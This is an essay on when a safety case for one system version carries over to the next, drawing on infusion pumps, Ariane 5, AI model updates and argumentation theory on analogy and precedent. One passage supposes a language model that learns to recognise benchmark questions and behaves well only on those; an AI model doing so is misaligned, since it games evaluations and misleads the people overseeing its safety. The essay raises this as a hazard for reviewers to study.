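# When a safety argument for one system carries over to the next version

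## Safety cases, system versions and the evidence at stake

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Companies in nuclear power, aerospace, car-making and health care write safety cases, usually for a regulator or customer who must decide whether to accept the system. Most systems change after they are accepted, as manufacturers bring out variants, software companies ship new releases, and AI developers retrain their models. Each time, somebody must decide how much of the old safety case still holds, and a common argument for reusing it is that the new system closely resembles the old one.

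Britain's nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases formally, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The UK Ministry of Defence now requires them too. Under the ministry's definition, repeated in its ASEMS guidance *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the case must show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". Both qualifications matter for later versions, because the old case no longer covers even an unchanged system if its users or surroundings change.

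### Claims, arguments and evidence

Many authors divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 112 studies, defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of an object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes facts people can trust. The argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim.

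An infusion pump is a bedside machine that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. One claim in its safety case might be that the pump sounds an alarm whenever the dose rate passes a hard limit. The evidence could be a model check, in which a program searches every state that a mathematical model of the pump can reach for one where the rate is over the limit and the alarm is silent. The argument is the reason to think that finding no such state supports the claim. It must include the premise that the model matches the real pump and covers every way the rate can rise. If an engineer later changes the pump but not the model, the old result is still true of the model, but it no longer supports a claim about the real pump.

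Engineers are meant to keep a safety case up to date from the first design work until the system goes out of use. Feakins and colleagues complain that much of the work on AI safety cases leaves this out. They say AI developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because tests at deployment found nothing bad, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, with testing as one step among many. Part of an argument from design decisions can still hold after a designer replaces one component. Tests of a finished model apply to the whole model, so it is much harder to tell which results still hold after a change. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, concedes some of this, treating safety cases as an aspiration and doubting that developers can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or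 nuclear power.

### Source systems, target systems and versions of an AI model

In an argument from one system to another, the source system is the one already accepted as safe, and the target system is the new system or version. For a manufacturer, the source is often a certified design, such as an aircraft type, and the target is a variant it wants to sell. A software company's source is usually its own earlier release. An AI developer's source is a model that it or an outside evaluator has already assessed. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a set of commitments for AI companies, calls an assessed model in this role a "safe reference model".

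Versions of an AI model are harder to compare than versions of ordinary software, which comes with version numbers and lists of changed lines. Training changes the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, and nobody can tell what the model will now do by reading the new weights. Developers save the weights at intervals, and each saved state is a checkpoint. Evaluators may test one checkpoint while the public gets a later one. A successor model is a later model from the same developer, whether the developer trained the earlier model further or started from scratch.

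*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes training as normally having at least two stages. Pre-training gives a language model its general abilities from a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model with smaller, specially prepared data, for instance to improve its mathematics or bring it closer to what people prefer. In the cases the paper plots, fine-tuning took less than 10% of the computing power used for training. The paper also reports a common view that fine-tuning needs no immediate oversight because it mostly adjusts a model's general capabilities without adding much to them.

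Safety evaluators measure propensities as well as capabilities, so that view would be incomplete even if it were right about capabilities. A capability is what a model can do when someone prompts and equips it well, while a propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice. The law firm BCLP, in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists offensive cyber skills and the ability to evade human oversight among the Code's examples of capabilities, and discriminatory bias and "lawlessness" among its examples of propensities. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives another example of a propensity, the tendency to hallucinate, or present invented facts as true. A short round of fine-tuning could leave a model's knowledge of chemistry unchanged but still change how readily the model shares it.

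Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, accept that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety, but show that the extent is hard to measure. Some of their fine-tuned models answered safety prompts incoherently, and automated judges were unreliable on such answers. Conclusions about the effect of fine-tuning could change with the choice of benchmark or judge. So the amount of extra computing is a poor guide to the size of the change in safety, and a single re-test may not be enough to establish it. OpenAI now wants structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model through rewards, usually after pre-training, so the later stages of training no longer look like a minor adjustment.

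Users sometimes get a new version without deciding to adopt it. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications run on another company's language model, which that company may update without notice. By June, a bank that assessed its customer-service assistant in March may be running a target system it has never examined.

### Carrying over the conclusion, the evidence or the method

People who say that a safety case "carries over" can mean different things. They may mean the conclusion, that the new version is safe because the old one is. They may mean particular evidence, such as test results or hours of service without an accident. Or they may mean only the method of argument, which they intend to use with new evidence.

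*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes a family of infusion pumps, some with a visual display and some without, to which designers add a programmable infusion feature. The feature brings a new alarm that the existing safety case does not cover, so the conclusion that the pump's alarms are all in order cannot carry over to pumps with the feature, even if they are otherwise alike. Some of the evidence does carry over. For the alarm on the dose rate's hard limits, the old model-checking result remains valid for existing pumps without a display, but engineers must recheck those with one. Engineers can keep some other evidence in the same branch of the case for all the pumps, because it does not depend on the changed model of the pump. They can also reuse the method, applying the same kind of model check to the new alarm as to the old ones.

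Each of these transfers requires a different degree of similarity. The conclusion carries over only if every difference between the systems is harmless, including differences nobody has thought to look for. A test result carries over only if the features it depends on are the same in both systems, even if the rest differ. The method can be reused whenever the same sort of safety problem comes up again. Safety engineers have long reused methods through argument patterns, which *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) describes as templates, generalised from successful arguments, with placeholders for the details of each system. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) distinguishes such a pattern from an assurance case, which is filled in for one system, one application and one environment. A pattern filled in carelessly is still worthless. Feakins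 and colleagues use the engineers' term "paper safety" for documents that merely rubber-stamp a decision.

It also follows that a failed transfer is not evidence that the target is dangerous. The target may be safe even if none of the source's test results apply to it, but its developer has to show that some other way.

### Why people reuse evidence, and what they can lose

The obvious reasons to reuse safety evidence are to save money and time. Certification is the most expensive and time-consuming part of developing safety-critical software, according to *DesCert* (2022), a project that set out to make it cheaper. Several certification practitioners interviewed for *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) spoke of "reusing as much evidence as possible" after minor changes. Evaluators generally leave unmodified parts alone and use regression tests, which repeat old tests on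 the new version, to find what a change has affected. One participant described products that could go two years before a re-evaluation. A certificate is also worth little if the evaluation outlasts the product. According to the same study, vendors and evaluators negotiate how much evidence to reuse, and vendors have an interest in calling a change small.

Reusing evidence from earlier versions saves money, but a better reason to do it is that some failures are so rare that no affordable test of the new version would reveal them. Suppose a machine fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is then e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the rate is below one failure per million hours, we need a failure-free run so long that a machine with that rate would have at most a 5% chance of completing it. That takes about three million hours, which is some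 340 years for a single machine or about four months for a thousand machines in continuous service. A manufacturer that releases new versions more often than that, and discards the record each time, will never have evidence this strong about the version it is selling.

The defence guidance ASEMS counts reuse across similar types of system among the advantages of safety cases, and lets one report cover several minor variants. Where data to well-known standards already exist, a project may argue for fewer new analyses and trials. But a contractor who relies on previous experience with a system should demonstrate that the data apply to the updated one. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) describes the aim as reusing the parts of an old safety case "as much and as soundly as possible", though these two goals often conflict. Engineers have developed methods for tracing which parts of a case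 a change affects.

The first flight of Ariane 5 is the standard example of the damage. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) reports that on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, the rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded. Both of its inertial reference systems, the units that work out how the rocket is pointing and moving, had failed at the same time. The inquiry board concluded that the specification and design of their software were at fault. The older Ariane 4 had flown with the same type of unit and had never failed in this way. The board found that the software's designers had protected several variables against excessive values but not one related to horizontal velocity, and that nobody had fully worked out what values it could reach after lift-off. Ariane 4's path kept that value small for the first 40 seconds, but Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed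 faster and the value went over the limit.

The Ariane 4 record was sound evidence about Ariane 4, but it depended on a feature of the flight path that no one had written down as a condition, and that feature was different on the new rocket. The board also found that the reviews and tests during Ariane 5's development had not included adequate analysis and testing of the unit. A less visible harm of bad reuse is that it discourages testing, since a team that believes it already has the evidence has little reason to run the test that would prove it wrong.

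Evidence can also become outdated when the system hasn't changed. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) calls a safety case an ongoing process, partly because people keep discovering new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Last year's tests may therefore not cover the attacks that the same model faces today.

### Lee and colleagues on reasoning by analogy

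Of the papers discussed so far, only Lee and colleagues' treats resemblance as a distinct form of reasoning, alongside deductive, inductive, abductive and statistical reasoning. They define analogical reasoning as justifying safety by reference to "similar, previously validated systems, datasets, or operating environments". They see three uses for it: to transfer an argument from a comparable system with minor adaptation, to reuse templates for related applications or versions, and to give a novel system some initial support before there is enough test evidence. They add that the similarity itself needs careful justification, and that analogies weaken as systems diverge in architecture or context. The third use is in tension with this warning, because a truly novel system is the least likely to closely resemble one that has already been validated.

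Their example is a new AI-assisted diagnostic tool, System X. It has the same model architecture and data validation pipeline as System Y, which hospitals have used safely for two years. Only the interface has changed and all core safety features are identical, so X is "inferred to be safe by analogy".

The inference is weaker than it looks because two models with the same architecture (the layout of the neural network) can have different weights and give different diagnoses. If only the interface has changed, the weights must be the same, but somebody should check and record that they are.

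Earlier in the same paper, Lee and colleagues say that tool interfaces and user workflows strongly shape how a model behaves, and that nobody can assess its safety properties apart from the surrounding system. In a hospital, that system includes the doctor. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model misses 20 tumours in every 1,000 and that doctors using the old screen catch 18 of those 20, so two patients go home undiagnosed. Now suppose a redesign makes an ordinary change and shows the model's answer before the doctor has looked at the scan. Doctors, inclined to agree with the model, catch only 10 of the 20. Ten patients now go home undiagnosed, five times as many, although the model has not changed.

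Tests of the model on stored scans carry over to System X, provided that the weights and the image processing are the same. The two years of hospital use tested the model, the old screen and the doctors together, so that evidence carries over only if someone shows that doctors catch errors just as well with the new screen. A small trial with clinicians could show this. The meaning of "safely deployed" also needs to be made clear, because a hospital may learn of a missed tumour only long afterwards, or never. Argumentation theorists would call such checks "critical questions", the standard ways of testing whether an argument of a given kind holds up.

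An example that Lee and colleagues classify as inductive reasoning also relies on similarity. An updated language model meets or exceeds the safety benchmarks of two earlier versions, both used safely for over a year, and they infer that the new model is safe too. The scores are new evidence about the updated model, but the link between good scores and safe use comes from the old versions, and the inference assumes that this link still holds. The inference would fail if, for example, the new model had learned to recognise the benchmark's questions and behave well only on those.

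## The argument from analogy and the argument from precedent

When Lee and colleagues infer that System X is safe because System Y was, they use a pattern of reasoning also found in courtrooms and family arguments. Theorists who study everyday reasoning call common patterns like this argumentation schemes. *Argumentation Schemes* (Walton, Reed and Macagno, 2008) collects dozens of them, many with matching critical questions. A listener provisionally accepts an argument that fits a scheme, but no longer has to accept its conclusion if someone asks a critical question and the arguer has no adequate answer.

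### The scheme for analogy

The simplest scheme for analogy in the book compares two cases, C1 and C2, with respect to some proposition A. Walton (2010), in *Similarity, precedent and argument from analogy*, calls it the basic scheme:

- Similarity premise: generally, C1 is similar to C2.
- Base premise: A is true in C1.
- Conclusion: A is true in C2.

*Argumentation Schemes for Argument from Analogy* (Walton, 2014) uses C1 for the source case and C2 for the target case. Suppose hospitals have used an infusion pump (C1) for years, and its maker releases a model with a lighter battery (C2). Let A be the claim that the pump sounds an alarm whenever the dose rate passes a hard limit. The new pump is like the old one, and A is true of the old one, so A should be true of the new one too.

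Nothing in the basic scheme connects the similarity to A. The same two premises would support the claim that the new pump runs as long on one charge as the old one, which is an unreliable inference if the battery has changed. Walton, Reed and Macagno's second version of the scheme therefore adds a premise that the observed similarity is relevant to the further similarity being inferred. For the alarm, the maker might say that both pumps have the same flow sensor, buzzer and software, and that these parts make the alarm sound, whereas the pumps having the same color would be irrelevant.

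Walton has doubts about this version because it is unclear what "relevant" means and what the "further similarity" is. In a safety case, the further similarity is simply that the safety claim holds for both systems. Relevance is much harder to define, and philosophers have offered several theories of it.

People who argue from similar cases seldom state the relevance premise. In *Reconceiving Argument Schemes as Descriptive and Practically Normative*, Larson and Morrison (2023) studied how American lawyers and judges use earlier cases in copyright disputes. Of 2,146 uses of an earlier case as an example, 92% gave facts about that case, 90% gave its outcome and 84% gave facts about the present one. Only 11% even arguably included a claim that those facts were relevant.

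How alike two cases look is a bad guide to whether one is relevant to the other. Walton's main example is a California lawsuit over who owned the ball from Barry Bonds's record 73rd home run, in which law professors cited old cases about foxes, fish, ducks and whales. A baseball doesn't look like any of these animals, but in each dispute one person was trying to catch something and another got in the way. Engineers more often face the reverse problem, in which two systems look alike but differ in the one respect that matters. The guidance units of Ariane 4 and Ariane 5, for example, had to handle different flight paths.

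### The critical questions, restated for a new version

The second version of the scheme comes with four critical questions, which apply to a new version of a system as follows.

1. *Is A true in the source case?* Was the old system really safe, or has nobody noticed it failing? If hospitals keep no record of missed alarms, a pump will have a clean history whether or not its alarm works.
2. *Are the two cases similar in the respects cited?* Does the new system have the features that the argument relies on, and has somebody checked the system itself and not just its drawings? A supplier may have changed the sensor and kept the part number.
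3. *Are there important differences between them?* Which changes could make the safety claim false? A lighter battery might not have the power to drive the buzzer when it is nearly flat.
4. *Is there another case that is similar to the source, but in which A is false?* Has a system like this one failed?

The question about other failures covers two separate searches. The first is for a failure in a system that resembles the old pump. If a third pump had the same sensor, buzzer and software as the old one and its alarm still failed, those parts are not enough to guarantee a working alarm, and the old pump's good record must be partly due to something else. The second is for a failure in a system that resembles the target, here the new pump. Walton diagrams the third case this way in what he calls argument from counter-analogy. A rival's pump that went silent after a change to the same lighter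 battery may have little in common with the old pump, but it shares the change that was made in the new one.

In Larson and Morrison's sample, which the paper acknowledges is small, opposing lawyers most often answered an argument from an earlier case by pointing out a relevant difference. This made up 44% of their replies. Among judges the figure was 56%, and no judge answered by citing a similar case that had gone the other way. Safety reviewers should look for such counterexamples, because a failure in a similar system is often the easiest warning to obtain.

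### Precedent as a reason to decide alike

An analogy gives somebody a reason to believe that the new system is safe. A precedent gives somebody a reason to treat the new system as they, or an authority over them, treated the old one. Walton's scheme for precedent runs like this:

- Previous case premise: C1 is a case that someone has already decided.
- Previous ruling premise: the decision-maker in C1 applied rule R and reached finding F.
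- New case premise: C2 still awaits a decision.
- Similarity premise: C2 is similar to C1 in relevant respects.
- Conclusion: the decision-maker should apply R to C2 and reach F.

None of these premises requires F to have been correct. An argument from analogy requires A to be true of the source, but an argument from precedent requires only that someone decided the earlier case a certain way.

Stevens (2016), in *Reasoning by Precedent*, a thesis on the common law, illustrates the difference between analogy and precedent with a teenager, Maggie, who wants to go to a concert. Maggie can tell her mother that a friend's mother, whom her mother respects, has said yes. This is an analogy, and it gives her mother some reason to think that a good parent could agree. Maggie cannot cite the decision as a precedent, because her mother has no duty to decide as other mothers do. A precedent needs a rule,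 official or unofficial, that requires some decisions to be consistent with others. Under such a rule, the earlier decision counts "solely because of its historical pedigree", a phrase Stevens quotes from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer.

Larson and Morrison report that many legal theorists think deference to precedent only makes a difference when the earlier decision was wrong. If it was right, the court could reach the same result from the same principles. So the two arguments are easiest to tell apart when the earlier approval was a mistake.

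### When the first approval was a mistake

Suppose a regulator approves a pump, P, because its alarm passed every test. Engineers later discover that the testers always used a full battery, and that P's alarm fails when the battery is low. Meanwhile, another company has applied to sell a pump, Q, with the same alarm circuit and battery, citing P's approval.

The argument from analogy fails because its base premise, that P's alarm always sounds, is false. The more alike the pumps are, the more reason there is to expect the same fault in Q.

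The argument from precedent still holds after the fault in pump P is discovered, because the regulator did approve P and pump Q is like it in the relevant respects. Q's maker can fairly complain if the regulator rejects Q while leaving a rival with the same fault on sale. Consistency is therefore a reason to treat the two pumps alike, but the regulator can do that either by approving Q or by rejecting Q and withdrawing its approval of P. Only the second option protects patients.

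Some officials cannot overturn a decision they think is mistaken. As Stevens describes the common law, a court may overrule a precedent if it ranks no lower than the court that set it and finds the decision seriously unjust or legally improper. A lower court must follow even a decision it thinks wrong, unless it can find a relevant difference between the cases. A regulator reconsidering its own approval is roughly like a court that can overrule, while an inspector applying a ruling from head office is closer to a lower court. Regulators in different countries may have no duty to follow each other's decisions. Stevens gives the example of a professor, Sally, whose student asks for an extension on the grounds that another professor granted one. Sally can accept that the circumstances are the same and still deny that any rule requires her to follow her colleague's decisions.

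An earlier approval can also be evidence. If a careful regulator examined P and passed it, P was probably safe. But this inference relies on the regulator's expertise, and it loses most of its strength once we learn that the testers never tried a low battery. That discovery would not weaken the approval as a precedent.

Precedent is a proper guide to decisions that evidence alone cannot settle, such as how much risk to tolerate. If a regulator has tolerated one missed alarm per million infusions from earlier pumps, fairness is a good reason to hold Q to the same limit. But whether Q meets that limit is a question of fact, which earlier decisions cannot settle.

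### Whether precedent rests on analogy

Walton treats argument from precedent as a species of argument from analogy, because its similarity premise relies on the basic scheme for analogy. Stevens agrees that precedent has an analogy at its core but divides the argument into two steps. First, an argument by analogy establishes that two cases are "legally the same". Then a rule requires courts to decide such cases alike. This rule explains why a judge bound by precedent must follow a good analogy that Maggie's mother would be free to reject.

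In Stevens's account, the judge is the audience for this argument and must test it. The judge reads the new case as charitably as possible in light of the earlier court's opinion, then asks critical questions. Did the earlier court have authority over this one? Does the new case contain a counterpart to every fact on which the earlier decision rested? Does existing law put any of those facts in different categories? If the precedent passes, the judge must still look for differences that would justify a different result.

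The requirement that *every* fact have a counterpart is useful for safety arguments too. Stevens invents a precedent in which Kara throws a piano off a balcony without looking and injures a passer-by. In the new case, Sarah leans a headboard against a street lamp, also without looking, and the lamp breaks and injures a man on a bench. If Sarah had looked first, one of the grounds for convicting Kara would be missing, and the precedent would not apply, however well the other facts matched. Similarly, suppose a regulator approved a hospital pump because it had a reliable alarm and because a nurse checked it every hour. A version for use at home may have an identical alarm, but no nurse checks it, so part of the basis for the approval is missing.

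Other legal theorists think that comparing cases contributes little to the argument. On their view, as Larson and Morrison explain it, a lawyer must extract a covering rule from the earlier case, such as "everything with features x, y and z is W", and apply it to the new one. Once the lawyer has that rule, the earlier case is logically redundant. Similarly, a manufacturer that could prove that every pump with a given circuit and a given minimum voltage sounds its alarm would not need to mention its old pump. It needs the comparison when it cannot prove such a rule. AI developers are nearly always in that position, because they cannot work out a model's behaviour from its weights.

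Stevens rejects rule-based accounts but concedes that analogy-based accounts have their own weakness, because a judge can always find some similarity or difference between two cases. Larson and Morrison found no lawyer or judge who objected that an argument from an earlier case lacked a covering rule. They do not take this as proof that such arguments are acceptable, because lawyers and judges ignored so many of them.

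This dispute matters less for safety than one might expect, because on both Walton's and Stevens's accounts someone must still show that the two systems are alike in the relevant ways. Precedent adds a duty to be consistent, but the case of pump P shows that a regulator can owe an applicant consistency without having any reason to think its product is safe.

### Lumer's objection

A more damaging criticism applies to the schemes themselves. *Walton's Argumentation Schemes* (Lumer, 2016) holds that a good argument leads its audience to a justified belief by giving them checkable conditions that are enough to make the conclusion true or at least acceptable. *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes* (Lumer, 2022) calls an argument that meets this standard "argumentatively valid". Lumer judged that 79 of the 104 schemes and sub-schemes in Walton, Reed and Macagno's book fail.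 Eighteen of those need only simple additions, but 57 have no easy repair, including nearly all the schemes for analogy.

Missing premises are a large part of the problem. In an example from Larson and Morrison, a court has found one defendant liable for fraud. That defendant wore a baseball cap and dealt with the plaintiff on a Tuesday afternoon, and so did the defendant in a new case. An argument from these facts has all the premises that lawyers in the study usually supplied, but it gives no reason to find the new defendant liable.

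Defenders of the schemes can reply that a scheme was never meant to prove its conclusion. According to Godden and Walton (2007), a successful argument of this kind creates a presumption and shifts the burden of proof to whoever objects. When the objector asks a critical question, the burden moves back to the arguer, and the exchange continues until one side has nothing to add. Walton and colleagues defend using such arguments when people must act before all the evidence is in, provided they stay ready to retract the conclusion.

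Lumer answers that the quality of an argument cannot depend on who is listening. The same argument may convince a gullible listener and fail with a clever one, and on the burden-shifting account it succeeds if nobody thinks of the right question. Evidence from real courts does not help the account's defenders either. Larson and Morrison looked at 155 arguments that relied on earlier cases without giving a covering rule. Opposing lawyers ignored 59% of them and judges ignored 70%, so making the argument put no burden on anyone. The paper suggests that the premises were too thin to require a reply, and that lawyers have page limits and judges have too many cases.

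Lumer's objection is especially serious for safety cases, because the developer knows far more about the new system than the reviewer does. A reviewer who does not know about the lighter battery cannot ask about it. If the comparison with the old pump creates a presumption of safety, the developer gains by saying as little as possible about what has changed. Burden-shifting is reasonable in a discussion between equals but a poor standard for deciding whether a pump is safe.

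Lumer would move the content of the critical questions into the argument as premises, so that everyone can see what the conclusion depends on. Lumer's repaired version of the argument from expert opinion adds a premise about how often experts are right and another that the audience has no better relevant information, and the conclusion is then a probability.

One can try the same repair on analogy. Suppose a regulator has records of 200 pumps that came to market as close variants of safe ones, and 190 of them proved safe. If we knew nothing else about a new variant, we would then give it a 95% chance of being safe. This argument is legitimate, but it suggests that resemblance alone may be weak support for a safety claim, since few regulators would accept a one-in-twenty chance that a pump is dangerous. The 95% figure also depends on which pumps count as close variants. For a new kind of system,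 there may be no such records. Lumer allows estimates where nobody has measured the frequency, but guessing how often similar systems are similarly safe comes close to assuming the conclusion.

### A scheme for safety claims

The scheme below follows Lumer's advice to state the premises but omits the frequency, which developers can rarely supply. S is the source system, T is the target system, and A is a single safety claim, such as the claim about the alarm. A relevant difference is one that could change whether A is true.

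1. **Source.** A is true of S in its stated use and environment, and evidence E supports this.
2. **Basis.** E supports A because S, its use and its environment have certain features, which the developer lists.
3. **Match.** T, its use and its environment have the same features, and somebody has checked this on T itself.
4. **Differences.** The developer has searched for relevant differences between S and T, and has shown that A still holds despite each one it found.
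5. **Failures elsewhere.** A is not known to have failed in any system that shares the listed features, or that resembles T where T departs from S, unless the developer can show why that failure does not bear on T.
6. **No better evidence.** Neither the developer nor the reviewer has better evidence about T that points the other way.

*Conclusion:* it is reasonable to accept A for T provisionally, and, on this argument alone, with no more confidence than E justified for S.

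The developer has to establish all six premises, whether or not a reviewer asks about them. The source premise requires A to be true of S, so a past approval is not enough. For this reason, the regulator in the earlier example could not use P to defend Q. The scheme covers one claim at a time, so a developer may succeed in using it for the alarm but not for the battery.

The reasoning behind Ariane 5 failed at the basis premise because nobody had listed the older rocket's flight path among the features that mattered. The engineers could still have caught the error by checking the differences premise. They knew that Ariane 5 flew a different path, and could have asked which software values depended on it.

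Small doubts about each of the six premises also add up. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each one, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. To be 95% sure of all six, the reviewer would have to be about 99.1% sure of each.

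## Which similarities matter for safety

A developer who reuses a safety argument has to list the features that made the old system safe, then look for differences that could make the new one dangerous. Both tasks require some idea of which features matter, and the developer can't get that from resemblance alone. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that any two things are alike in countless ways. An infusion pump and a rocket, for example, both contain metal and weigh more than a gram. Calling two things similar therefore tells us almost nothing unless we say in what respect. The argumentation theorists Walton and Hyra (2018) make a related distinction in *Analogical Arguments in Persuasive and Deliberative Contexts* between analogies that only point out a likeness and those that argue for something.

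### Why counting does not help

Many similarities do not necessarily add up to a good argument. John Stuart Mill held in 1843 that if A and B agree in nine out of ten known properties, there is a 0.9 probability that B has any further property of A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) objects that nobody has a settled way of counting properties. For example, Ariane 5 inherited its guidance unit from Ariane 4. An engineer who lists the gyroscopes, accelerometers, computer and software as shared, and the flight path as different, gets four matches out of five, or 80%. Listing 50 software modules separately raises the score to 53 out of 54, or 98%, but doesn't make the rocket any less likely to explode. The choice of properties is also partisan, because an advocate of the analogy, who in a safety case is usually the manufacturer, will play up the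 similarities.

Some similarities even weaken the argument. Microbes found in frozen Antarctic lakes give some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today, but it was probably a better place for life then because cold hinders life. Similarly, a new pump that keeps its predecessor's weak battery is more like the old pump than one with a better battery would be, but its alarm is less reliable.

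### An engineer's sense of likeness

Experienced engineers may say that they don't count features but simply see that two systems are alike. The psychologist Amos Tversky studied such judgements in *Features of Similarity* (1977) and found that they depend on the direction of the comparison. People judged North Korea to be more like China than China was like North Korea. Tversky's model for the similarity of a to b was

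s(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

Here A and B are the features that a person associates with a and b, f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. People who ask how similar a is to b focus on a, so α is larger than β and features found only in a reduce the similarity score most. Tversky's participants could think of few features that North Korea had and China lacked, so these features reduced the score only a little.

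Tversky did not test this on safety engineers, but his model suggests that they may judge a new version to be more like the old one than the old one is like the new. When they say that the new version is like the old, the new version takes the place of North Korea in his comparison with China. Suppose they know of ten features that the systems share, six that only the old system has and one that only the new system has. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, and every feature equally prominent, the new system's similarity to the old is 10 − 0.8 − 1.2 = 8, while the old system's similarity to the new is 10 − 4.8 − 0.2 = 5. The new system seems so similar partly because nobody has used it long enough to discover more of its distinctive features.

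Judgements of similarity also depend on which other items are being compared. Tversky asked participants whether Sweden, Poland or Hungary was most like Austria, and they most often chose Sweden. When Norway replaced Poland, they most often chose Hungary. In the first set, Poland and Hungary formed a communist pair, which left Sweden as the match for Austria. In the second, Sweden and Norway formed a Scandinavian pair, which left Hungary. Similarly, a new pump will look more like its predecessor beside a rival's product than among twenty earlier pumps from the same maker, though its alarm is the same in both settings. An engineer's impression of similarity can be a good guide to what to check first, but it is weak evidence for a particular safety claim unless the engineer can say which features produced it and why the claim depends on them.

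### Relations between systems and within them

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed in 1966 that we set out an analogy in two columns. For the pump with the lighter battery, they might look like this:

| Feature | Old pump | New pump |
|---|---|---|
| Flow sensor | Type F | Type F |
| Alarm software | Release 3 | Release 3 |
| Battery | Heavy | Light |
| Alarm sounds above the dose limit | Yes | To be inferred |

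The table's rows show where the pumps match, which Hesse called horizontal relations, and its columns show how the features of a single pump depend on one another, which she called vertical relations. The batteries differ, but this matters only if the alarm depends on the battery, which is a vertical relation.

Hesse required that the vertical relations be causal and that the target not be known to lack any property essential to them. (Hesse also required the two cases to share observable features, which would exclude good analogies in mathematics.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers both requirements sensible but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and suggested that metal points would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to metal points,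 but his argument was still good for its purpose, which was to justify an experiment. Which properties count as essential depends on the conclusion. The pump's battery may be essential to the alarm but irrelevant to whether the tubing contaminates the drug.

Paul Bartha's 2010 account begins with the vertical relations and sets two conditions. The first, *prior association*, is a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the feature we want to infer. The second, *potential for generalization*, requires some reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, and no known critical difference that would break it. Bartha gives an example from geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, so perhaps the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. To assess this, Bartha would list the assumptions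 used in the proof about rectangles and check whether any of them fails in three dimensions.

In a safety case, the explanation of why the old system is safe plays the role of a proof. If a pump has never failed but nobody can say why, engineers have no list of assumptions to check against the new pump. Requiring an explanation is more demanding than it may seem, because a long record of service often leads people to stop asking for one.

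But Bartha's conditions are too lenient for safety. They are meant to show that a conclusion deserves investigation, whereas a regulator has to decide whether to let people use the machine. Under these conditions, a critical difference also defeats the argument only if somebody knows about it. John Maynard Keynes used the term "neutral analogy" for features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. If nobody has checked whether the new battery can drive the buzzer, the argument still meets Bartha's conditions, but a safety argument should go no further until somebody has checked. A later paper, *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme*, adds that criteria like these still rely on ambiguous words such as "essential", "relevant" and "critical".

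### When one case settles another

Davies and Russell defined relevance exactly in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987). Their example is two 1982 Mustangs with the same engine and trim. If one is worth about $3,500, the other very probably is too, but if one is red, we can infer nothing about the other's colour. The cars are equally similar in both cases, but only the inference about price works, because make, model, year and condition determine a car's price and not its colour.

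Davies and Russell call a statement that some features settle another a determination rule. In its simplest form, the rule that P determines whether Q reads:

(∀x P(x) → Q(x)) ∨ (∀x P(x) → ¬Q(x))

Suppose the rule is that either everything with P has Q or nothing with P does. We have to examine a source, S, that has P to find out which. If S has Q, then so does everything else with P, including the target. This conclusion is certain if the rule is true.

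Here, we could not use the rule to determine whether the target has Q without the source. This partly answers the objection that a covering rule makes the source redundant. Liao (2024) also rejects this objection in *The Distinctiveness Problem of Analogical Arguments*.

For features with more than two possible values, the rule becomes:

∀x, y (F(x) = F(y) → G(x) = G(y))

Whether a safety claim is true depends on the system, its use and its surroundings. If a new version matched the old one in everything that affects the claim, and the claim was true of the old version, it would also be true of the new one.

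Few developers know enough to use such a rule. F has to be complete. If the alarm depends on room temperature and F omits it, the rule is false. The developer also needs to know the value of every feature in F for both systems, and the old system's makers may never have measured some of them. The values must be equal, because the rule does not cover values that are merely close. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible combinations, and a safe source shows only that its own combination is safe. To cover a slightly weaker battery, the manufacturer needs to know something more, such as that the alarm works at any voltage above some minimum, and that has to come from physics or testing.

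According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, determination rules probably don't justify most real analogies. Researchers test drugs on animals without knowing every factor that matters, and they do so partly to catch reactions that no theory predicted. Establishing a determination rule for such a case would be at least as hard as justifying the original analogy. Davies and Russell concede that acquiring the rules is an unsolved problem, and suggest deriving them from known facts or estimating them from many examples. Davies also proposed a statistical counterpart, "uniformity", in *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988). A determination rule is still useful as a standard, because it shows what a developer would have to know for the old system's safety to prove the new one's, and therefore how much of a real argument is assumed.

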